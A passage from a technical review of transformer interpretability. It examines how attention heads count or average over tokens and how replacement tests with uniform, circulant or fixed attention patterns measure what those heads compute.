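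Small models can learn something similar. In *Contextual Counting*, Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to count the 1s inside marked regions of a string of 0s and 1s. In the best model, the head that produces the answer attends only to the 1s in the relevant region and to the start token. If each 1 gets $r$ times the weight of the start token, then with $m$ ones the start token's weight is $1/(1 + rm)$, so the proportions of the two kinds of value vector in the head's output determine $m$.

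Three of the learned solutions did about equally well on strings like those in training, but only one also worked both on shorter strings and on strings with three regions instead of four. Another failed with three regions, and the third failed on shorter strings. Golkar and colleagues traced these differences to which tokens each solution weighed the 1s against.

### Estimating the length of a line

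Emails, source code and many other texts break lines before a fixed width. To predict the next newline, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

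Attention contributes about four times as much to the count as the MLPs do, and five heads in the first layer do much of the counting. For the first few tokens of a line, each of these heads attends only to the latest newline. It then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens, so the newline's share falls. The weight left on the newline roughly measures the current position in the line, and the lengths of the other tokens adjust this estimate.

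The head L0H1, for example, stays on the newline for about four tokens and then reads roughly the previous four to eight:

| Where L0H1 attends | What it writes about the character count |
|---|---|
| Only the newline | Raises 5–20, lowers 30–80 |
| No newline, tokens of ordinary length | About 40 |
| No newline, tokens shorter than 4 characters | Raises 10–35, lowers counts above 40 |
| No newline, tokens of 5 characters or more | The reverse |
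| The newline and other tokens | A blend in proportion to the weights |

The default of 40 characters is based on typical text. If the newline gets no attention, the line probably has about eight tokens of about five characters each.

On this account, L0H1 can't distinguish a line of 60 characters from one of 100, because it has stopped attending to the newline in both cases. But the other heads stop attending to the newline at different points, so the sum of the heads' outputs covers a wider range of counts. Each first-layer head's output varies almost along a straight line, while the sum traces a curve on which nearby counts are easier to tell apart.

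Gurnee and colleagues measured the combined estimate with 150 probes, one for each possible count. They applied the probes to the sum of the head outputs and took the count whose probe responded most strongly. The estimate from the five first-layer heads had an $R^2$ of 0.93 with the true count. The estimate from eleven heads in the first two layers had an $R^2$ of 0.97, because the second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

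### How much of this is averaging

A toy model from Gurnee and colleagues makes it easier to separate the average from the rest of what such a head does. In the model, a single head gives each token since the newline a small fixed weight $\alpha$, so after $j$ tokens the newline has the remaining weight, $1 - \alpha j$. The newline's value vector is zero, and the other value vectors all point in the same direction, with lengths proportional to the number of characters in each token. The length of the output is then $\alpha$ times the number of characters in the line. This works only for up to $1/\alpha$ tokens.

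With $\alpha = 0.05$ and tokens that average 4.5 characters, this head behaves very differently from a uniform average:

| Length of the output | 4 tokens, 18 characters | 8 tokens, 36 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Toy head | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Uniform average including the newline | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Uniform average excluding the newline | 4.5 | 4.5 |

When the line doubles in length, the toy head's output doubles too, but the uniform averages change little or not at all. The cosine between any two of these vectors is still 1, because the count is encoded only in the vector's magnitude.

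If the approximation copies the head's actual newline weight and spreads the rest evenly, it matches the toy head exactly, since $0.2 \times 4.5 = 0.9$. But the even average supplies only the typical token length. The number of tokens comes from the copied newline weight. So here the head counts tokens through the shrinking caused by an attention sink.

The real heads depart further from an average. Attending to the newline contributes to their output by writing a low count, and most of them also give longer tokens more weight. A fixed weighted average doesn't fit either, because at position 50 the latest newline could be three tokens back in one text and fifteen in another, so the weights would also have to depend on that distance. L0H1 comes closest to a plain average after the newline has dropped out, when it spreads its attention over a short window of recent tokens.

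### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the heads' count, not the averaging. In one experiment, they removed the directions that represent the count from an early layer. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. In another, they took a passage whose last line had reached 42 characters and replaced the average vector for 42 with those for other counts. Changing six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

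They also examined the heads on other kinds of text, where some that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended instead to "@@", which marks sections in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the same passage without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. They tried 180 two-character insertions. Most lowered the probability only moderately, and those that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to lower it more.

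None of these experiments replaced a head's output with an average or measured the cosine between the two. Outside researchers can't run these tests on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, but they could try them on open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same kind of count in open models in *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*. Their code is public and covers models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families.

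A later step of the mechanism does recur in another model. In Haiku, "boundary heads" compare the count with the line width and attend to the newline when the line is nearly full. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same arrangement of queries and keys in three heads of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence with a set number of words, these heads read the target length from a single token in the prompt instead of averaging over tokens. That token's value vector stays the same throughout the sentence, so its contribution to each head's output changes only in magnitude, as in the toy model. The combined contribution is largest just before the sentence should end.

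### One head with three behaviours

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining what a head does across a broad range of text. They used it on a head that earlier work on Haiku had identified as measuring the width of finished lines, with help from the character-counting heads in the layer below. They found that it attends in three situations:

- **Newlines:** it attends from a newline to a previous newline, as the earlier work had found.
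- **Years:** the tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** it often attends from a later piece of a word to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The team first noticed these behaviours by reading examples and checking which tokens attended to which. They then collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced the largest outputs, and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. In all three plots, the behaviours formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect attention.

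For the years, they also broke down individual attention scores into contributions from interpretable features. The largest came from a feature for "1" at the earlier token and a feature for the three-digit ending at the later one. This suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the feature analysis had revealed.

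There is good evidence that the head has several behaviours. The evidence that it has only three is weaker and comes from browsing examples, few of which fell outside the three groups. The team proposed but did not run a more direct test, which would involve building three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original.

In each of these behaviours, the head picks out a particular earlier token, so it isn't an averaging head with a few exceptions. But an averaging head could have similar exceptions, and a test on wrapped prose could easily miss them. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so checking a head on ordinary text no longer takes much work.

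Carefully chosen examples can also make an explanation of a head look more complete than it is. Another head in the HeadVis study seemed to pick out items that don't belong. The team wrote 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the other four. Yet some of the ordinary texts on which the head was most active had nothing to do with places.

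### What a mean score hides

Suppose that a head has a cosine of 0.98 with the uniform average at 90% of positions and 0.10 at the other 10%. Its mean cosine is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.892.$$

A head can have a mean score of 0.89 because it computes a slightly imperfect average at every position, or because it computes the average at some positions and does something else at others.

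| Cosine with the uniform average | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 everywhere | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 at 90% of positions, 0.10 at 10% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 at 99% of positions, 0.10 at 1% | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The 5th percentile separates the first two heads but misses the exceptions in the third. Years make up far less than 5% of most text, so quantiles alone would probably miss a behaviour like the one for 1776.

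The mean also counts every position equally, regardless of the size of the head's output there. If the second head's outputs are five times as long at the exceptional 10% of positions as elsewhere, those positions contain 74% of its total squared output. The uniform average then accounts for at most 26% of that total, even with the best possible rescaling at every position, so by this measure the second behaviour is the head's main one.

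It therefore makes sense to report the fit separately for each context, along with that context's share of the positions and of the squared output. For a head like the one in Haiku, the contexts might be newlines, second halves of years, later pieces of words, and everything else. Researchers should choose the contexts before seeing the scores, or check them on new texts afterwards.

Grouping by the current token won't find every exception, because some depend on other tokens in the text. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) examined rules of the form "when this token follows that one, the feature is active". Between 5% and 25% of the examples that fitted a rule also contained a distractor, a third token that drew attention away from the relevant one and tended to weaken the output.

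A difference between contexts doesn't always mean there is a second mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find the parts of five Pythia models that copy repeated sequences, first for rare tokens and then for more common ones. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other kind of token. A comparable check for an averaging claim would estimate the weights in one context and apply them in another. If they fit equally well in both, the low score probably has a cause other than a second mechanism, such as value vectors that vary more.

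### Examining the worst fits

Reading the positions where the average fits worst can reveal contexts that nobody thought to list. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the worst cases for published circuits, including one in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on other sentences. The KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's averaged 5.15, but was 9.25 at the 99th percentile and 14.64 in the worst of a million cases. Many of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so they suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

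A bad fit doesn't always reveal a missing mechanism. In a circuit for choosing a later year, the worst cases replaced a year with a high ending, such as 94, with one ending in 01. A large divergence was predictable because few endings are possible after 94, while almost all are possible after 01. With cosine, the worst scores often come from positions where the head's output is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. Ranking positions by the length of the error as well helps avoid examining only those positions.

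Adler and colleagues used a similar approach to study departures from a head's average over texts. For head L9H8, they decoded the eight vectors that departed most from what the token types predicted. All eight decodings contained the topic of the document, which suggests that the head carries information about it.

We can bound the bad cases with only 59 independent cosines. The chance that all of them lie above the true 5th percentile is $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, so the lowest is a safe lower bound on that percentile about 95% of the time. This bound may be far too low. The 4th percentile of a larger sample gives a tighter bound with the same confidence, but requires 1,282 samples by the formula of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso. Positions in the same text aren't independent because they share most of their value vectors, so the safe approach is to draw one position from each text.

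## What happens when attention is replaced by a fixed or uniform pattern

The result of a replacement test can disagree with a similarity score in either direction, because later layers respond to some parts of a head's output much more than to others. Let $e = o - \hat o$ be the error of the approximation, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output, which is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. For small errors, replacing $o$ with $\hat o$ changes the loss by

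$$\Delta L \approx -\,g \cdot e.$$

Cosine similarity and relative error depend on every part of the error $e$, but only the part along $g$ affects the loss, so a small error along $g$ can raise the loss more than a much larger one at right angles to it. If several heads change at once, their errors can also cancel or compound.

### What to put in place of the weights

Most studies replace only the attention weights and still compute the value vectors from the current text. The head's output therefore continues to depend on the words, unlike in causal scrubbing, which takes outputs from other texts. Three substitutes are common:

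| Substitute | Weights at position $n$ | Numbers to estimate for texts of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $1/n$ each | None |
| Causal circulant | One number for each distance back, rescaled to sum to one | 64 |
| The head's own average attention | The mean weight for each pair of positions over many texts | 2,080 |

In a causal circulant, a token's weight depends only on how far back it is, apart from rescaling to make the weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights for distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Position 3 uses all three unchanged. Position 2 uses only the first two, which are rescaled to 0.625 and 0.375. If the weights for all distances are equal, the result is the uniform average. The head's own average attention can represent an attention sink on the first token, but a circulant can't, because that token is at a different distance from every position.

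Replacing a head's attention with its average across texts is the easiest of these tests to pass, and passing it supports only the weakest claim, that the attention weights don't need to change from text to text. A perfect previous-token head would pass without any loss.

### Thornton's experiments on GPT-2

In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looked for heads that a circulant matrix could replace in four models of the GPT-2 family, including DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 Small. The method averages a head's attention matrix over four texts, using 64 tokens, and measures how much the average changes when its rows and columns shift together. A matrix with constant diagonals doesn't change and scores 0, while a random matrix scores about 1. Thornton calls heads that score below 0.5 positional heads and those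 that score above 0.9 content heads.

Thornton replaced the positional heads with their nearest circulants and evaluated the models on six other texts. As controls, Thornton gave the same number of the highest-scoring content heads either uniform attention or their own average attention. The table gives the perplexity after each replacement divided by the original perplexity.

| | DistilGPT-2 | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
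|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads replaced | 5 of 72 | 7 of 144 | 4 of 384 | 11 of 720 |
| Positional heads, circulant | 1.017 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Content heads, uniform | 1.444 | 1.889 | 1.015 | 1.054 |
| Content heads, own average attention | 1.015 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 1.001 |

In GPT-2 Small, the six lowest-scoring heads together gave a ratio of 1.003. The seventh, a first-layer head close to the 0.5 threshold, caused most of the remaining damage. Making attention uniform in seven content heads raised the loss by 0.64 nats per token, but replacing each head's attention with its own average pattern did not measurably raise it. These average patterns were very uneven, with a mean total variation distance from uniform of 0.85 to 0.91, so a head can tolerate fixed weights without being close to a uniform average.

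Attention sinks may explain much of the contrast between uniform and average attention, since a head that gives the first position more than 90% of its weight would be about that far from uniform. If the sink adds almost nothing to the output, uniform attention would make such a head's output at least about ten times as long, while average attention would keep the sink and roughly preserve the length. Thornton didn't rescale the uniform outputs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of their length from that of their content.

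Uniform attention did much less damage in the two larger models, perhaps because the test changed a smaller share of their heads, only about 1% in GPT-2 Medium. Thornton's use of circulants for every head that scored below 0.9 also did less damage in the larger models. Perplexity fell by 2.1% in GPT-2 Large with 64 heads replaced, but rose by 15.6% in GPT-2 Small with 20 replaced.

The GPT-2 controls differ from the main test in both the heads replaced and the substitute used. Thornton made a cleaner comparison in Gemma-2-2B, a more recent Google model, by applying circulants to both kinds of head. Replacing ten positional heads gave a ratio of 0.998, while replacing the ten highest-scoring content heads raised perplexity by 12.8%. The score therefore identifies heads that tolerate a circulant.

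### Heads that pass without averaging

Most of the seven positional heads in GPT-2 Small are not averaging heads. Four of them are first-layer heads 1, 3, 4 and 5, none of which is among the six that Gibson describes as averaging over about fifty tokens. Heads 1 and 5 instead attend to copies of the current token.

The likely explanation is that most tokens in a 64-token text have no earlier copy, so heads 1 and 5 attend mainly to the current token. Their average attention over four texts therefore puts most of its weight at distance zero, and replacing their attention with this fixed average does little harm where words rarely repeat. A text with many repeated names would be a harder test of the replacement.

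Thornton's score can also miss real averages. In a uniform average, the weight on the previous token falls from 1/2 at position 2 to 1/64 at position 64, so the diagonals of the matrix aren't constant. Thornton classes heads 0 and 10 of the first layer, both on Gibson's list, as content heads. The damage from deleting either one is outside the range of Thornton's plot.

### What deletion adds

If replacing a head's attention pattern does little harm, the average may be accurate or the model may hardly use the head. To measure how much each head matters, Thornton set the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small to zero one at a time. Perplexity rose by an average of 2.75% for positional heads and 2.89% for content heads. If these increases were additive, deleting all seven positional heads would raise perplexity by about 19%, compared with 2.5% for replacing them. The circulants therefore seem to preserve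 most of what these heads contribute.

The content heads are harder to judge. Across the whole model, deleting a head tended to do less harm the higher its score, with a rank correlation of −0.40. The model may therefore barely use the seven highest-scoring heads, in which case replacing their attention with its average would do little harm as long as the result wasn't disruptive. Deleting the same seven heads would help to settle this, but Thornton doesn't report that test.

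Other heads can also mask the effect of replacing a head's attention pattern if they carry the same information. One way to check is to replace the heads' patterns both separately and together. If replacing them together reduces performance much more than the sum of the separate reductions, the heads probably carry overlapping information.

Deleting heads can appear to help. Removing the 20 heads that were least harmful to delete lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity by 4.7% on eight texts, while removing 20 random heads multiplied it by 3.5. None of those 20 least harmful heads was among the 20 with the lowest scores, although about three would be by chance. Combining the 20 deletions with the seven circulants gave a perplexity 0.980 times the original, so the deletions account for all the improvement.

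With so few texts, differences of a few tenths of a percent mean little, including the one between 1.003 and 0.998. The choice of texts also affects which heads count as positional. Using other texts, some of them shorter, Thornton found between three and five such heads in GPT-2 Small instead of seven. Only the clearest cases, such as head 1 in the first layer, counted as positional every time.

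### A refitted probe is not a transferred probe

Thornton also checked whether the modified model was still useful for classifying the sentiment of film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. A logistic-regression probe reached 78.56% with the seven circulants in place, versus 79.13% for the original model. On two other tasks, the difference was at most 0.6 points in either direction. The 20 deletions lowered scores on these tasks by 0.5 to 3.2 points, which suggests that the lower perplexity they produced was partly peculiar to the eight texts.

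Each of these probes was fitted to the model it was tested on. Testing a probe fitted to one model on the other would be stricter, because a new probe can compensate for a change in scale or direction. Thornton's probes also read the output of the whole model, so a head could lose all its information about sentiment without affecting their accuracy if another part of the model supplied it.

### When the model can adapt

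Further training makes replacement look much cheaper. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, trained models of about the size of GPT-2 Small and froze the attention of 36 of the 144 heads. They chose the heads whose attention varied least from text to text and gave each one a pattern fitted to its average attention, of the form

$$w_{n,i} = \frac{e^{\alpha_i + \rho_{n-i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{n-j}}}.$$

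Here $\alpha_i$ is a preference for position $i$, which can represent an attention sink, and $\rho_{n-i}$ is a preference for a distance, as in a circulant. Using these two sets of numbers instead of a separate weight for every pair of positions changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

When the team froze the heads between 25% and 60% of the way through training, final perplexity was about 0.7% higher than with ordinary attention. Freezing the same number of heads after training had finished raised perplexity by 8.2%. So most of the immediate increase disappears if the rest of the model can keep training after the freeze.

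A small loss after such training is weak evidence about what a head originally computed. The team tried five kinds of fixed pattern, including one with randomly drawn preferences, and at this replacement rate they raised perplexity by 0.66% to 0.78%. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase, so the choice of heads mattered more than the choice of pattern. With half of the heads affected, deleting them was only slightly worse than giving them average attention, raising perplexity by 3.0% rather than 2.5%.

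A score based on cosine similarity in the residual stream predicted the immediate damage from replacing a single head better than the variance of the head's attention did. But choosing heads by low variance, rather than by the similarity score, gave a better model after further training.

The heads with low variance tended to spread their attention widely. Their entropy averaged 84% of the maximum, compared with 68% for other heads in the same layers, and they placed 19% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads. Fixed weights and broad averaging therefore often occur together, although neither guarantees the other.

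The team also tested Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, without further training. Fixing the attention patterns of 10% of its heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.37 percentage points over five tasks. Fixing a larger share lowered accuracy more.

### Replacing attention during training

Adler and colleagues used replacement to find out when context-dependent attention starts to matter during training. They studied three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using versions saved at different stages. The substitute, which ignores word order, was the same one they used in GPT-2 Small. They applied it to every head wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common types, which cover about 65% of positions.

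For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. Heads are close to uniform averages early in training. After adjusting for token frequency, a head's attention varies between token types by a factor of only about 1.5 at initialisation, compared with more than 20 by the end of training.

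This doesn't establish that a model uses those averages early in training. Its predictions at that stage mostly reflect how common each word is, which it can learn without reading the context. Setting the heads' output to zero in the same saved versions would show whether that output affects its predictions yet.

Replacing attention with this average began to increase the loss more after about step 128 in all three models. Later in training, larger models had lower losses than smaller ones when using their original attention, but their losses were similar when using the average. Much of the benefit of size therefore seems to depend on processing that the average leaves out.

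### Making uniform heads local

If a model really depended on uniform averages in its early layers, replacing them with something else should hurt. Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, found that it can slightly improve the answers of recent chat models. They sorted the heads in the first two layers with an index that compares each attention weight $a_{n,i}$ with the even weight $1/n$, averaged over all allowed pairs in a text of $T$ tokens:

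$$m = \frac{2}{T(T+1)} \sum_{i \le n} \max\!\left(n\,a_{n,i},\; \frac{1}{n\,a_{n,i}}\right).$$

An exactly uniform head has an index of 1. In each layer, the team labelled the heads with the lowest values "uniform", those with the highest "local", and the rest "scattered". Local heads attend mostly to neighbouring tokens.

The labels are relative, so every layer has "uniform" heads even if none of its heads is close to uniform. The index is also very sensitive to tiny weights. A token with a thousandth of an even share of the attention adds 1,000 to the sum, so a head that averages evenly over nine tenths of the text and gives the rest almost no weight can have a very high index.

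Luo and colleagues replaced the most uniform 10% of heads in each of the two layers with local attention patterns taken from other heads in that layer. In a model with 32 heads per layer, this changes six heads. Across seven models and five sets of questions, average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 3.4. Most of the question sets had 1,000 questions, and in those sets one point equals ten answers.

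The reverse replacement, giving local heads uniform attention, was far more harmful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.2% to 7.5%, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 88.1% to 64.5%. The Qwen model also got none of the questions right on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, worse than guessing, so it had probably stopped producing usable answers.

Luo and colleagues conclude that uniform heads are often redundant. Masking a few of them had little effect, while masking even one local head seriously hurt performance. This suggests that the model can do without some of its most uniform heads on these tasks, but it doesn't test whether those heads compute averages. A head can compute an accurate average that the model doesn't need to answer short questions. Measuring the loss on long documents would be more likely to show whether the model uses a summary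 of the preceding text.

### Thirty heads with a constant output

A still simpler method replaces a head's output with one constant vector. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*. Each prompt gave five examples of adding the same unknown number $k$, such as 12 → 19 and 40 → 47, then a new number for the model to add $k$ to. The model was right 87% of the time.

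The team found 33 heads whose outputs carry the information needed for the task. For each $k$, they averaged each head's output over many prompts, added up the 33 averages, and inserted the sum into prompts that contained no examples. This produced the right answer 85% of the time. When they replaced the averages for 30 of the heads with each head's mean output over all the tasks, which is the same for every $k$, accuracy was still 79%.

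So the 30 heads must contribute to the sum, but their contribution can be almost independent of $k$. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of these heads carry information about format, for example that the answer should be a number. The constant vectors are averages over prompts, so the result is not evidence that the heads average over tokens. The team also tested the heads by adding vectors to prompts without examples, which differs from replacing the heads while the model reads the examples.

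They did run that kind of replacement for the other three heads. Setting all three to their mean outputs in the original five-example prompts cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to each of 20 random sets of three other heads from the 33 almost never lowered accuracy below 86%.

The most important of these three heads comes closer to averaging over tokens. It attends mainly to the answers in the examples, and each answer supplies an estimate of $k$. If the head weighted five estimates equally, and each had an error of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average would be

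$$\frac{\sigma^2}{25}\,(5 + 2S),$$

where $S$ is the sum of the correlations between the ten pairs of errors. Independent errors give $0.2\sigma^2$. Hu and colleagues found that the signals from different examples were mostly negatively correlated, with negative correlations that summed to −2.01 on average and positive ones that summed to 0.27. With $S = -1.74$, the variance is about $0.06\sigma^2$, so the combined estimate would be considerably more accurate than an average of independent ones.

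The team describes this as self-correction that goes beyond simple averaging, but the head itself could be taking a plain average. The correction could come from earlier layers, where the vectors for later examples can already reflect earlier ones. Replacing the head's weights with even weights over the five answers would test this, because it would leave the negative correlations in the value vectors unchanged.

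### Earlier work on fixed attention

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced every attention matrix in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts. These older models read text in both directions and are mainly used for classification. With a new classifier fitted to each modified model, the average relative drop in performance was only 8%. Replacing half of the matrices made little difference.

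The 8% is easier to interpret alongside the results for removing attention altogether. The last column below uses the usual scale for replacement tests, where removing attention scores zero.

| RoBERTa-base task | Original | Average attention | No attention | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
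| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Average attention was therefore very useful for finding names but contributed little to judging whether one sentence implies another, even though the raw score on that task fell only from 0.78 to 0.69. The loss was also larger for predicting masked words, the models' original training task, and stronger models generally lost more than weaker ones. Few of the average matrices were close to uniform. In about 90% of them, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours.

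In *Scratching Visual Transformer's Back with Uniform Attention*, Hyeon-Woo, Yu-Ji and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, with uniform attention built in from the start. According to the 2022 version of the paper, replacing one head in every layer with a uniform average raised a small model's accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark from 79.9% to 80.1%.

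Ordinary heads in such models already spread their attention widely, with an average entropy as high as 4.4, equivalent to an even average over about 80 of the 197 positions. When the team supplied a uniform average in every layer, the learned attention became less spread out, as one would expect if some heads had been doing part of that averaging.
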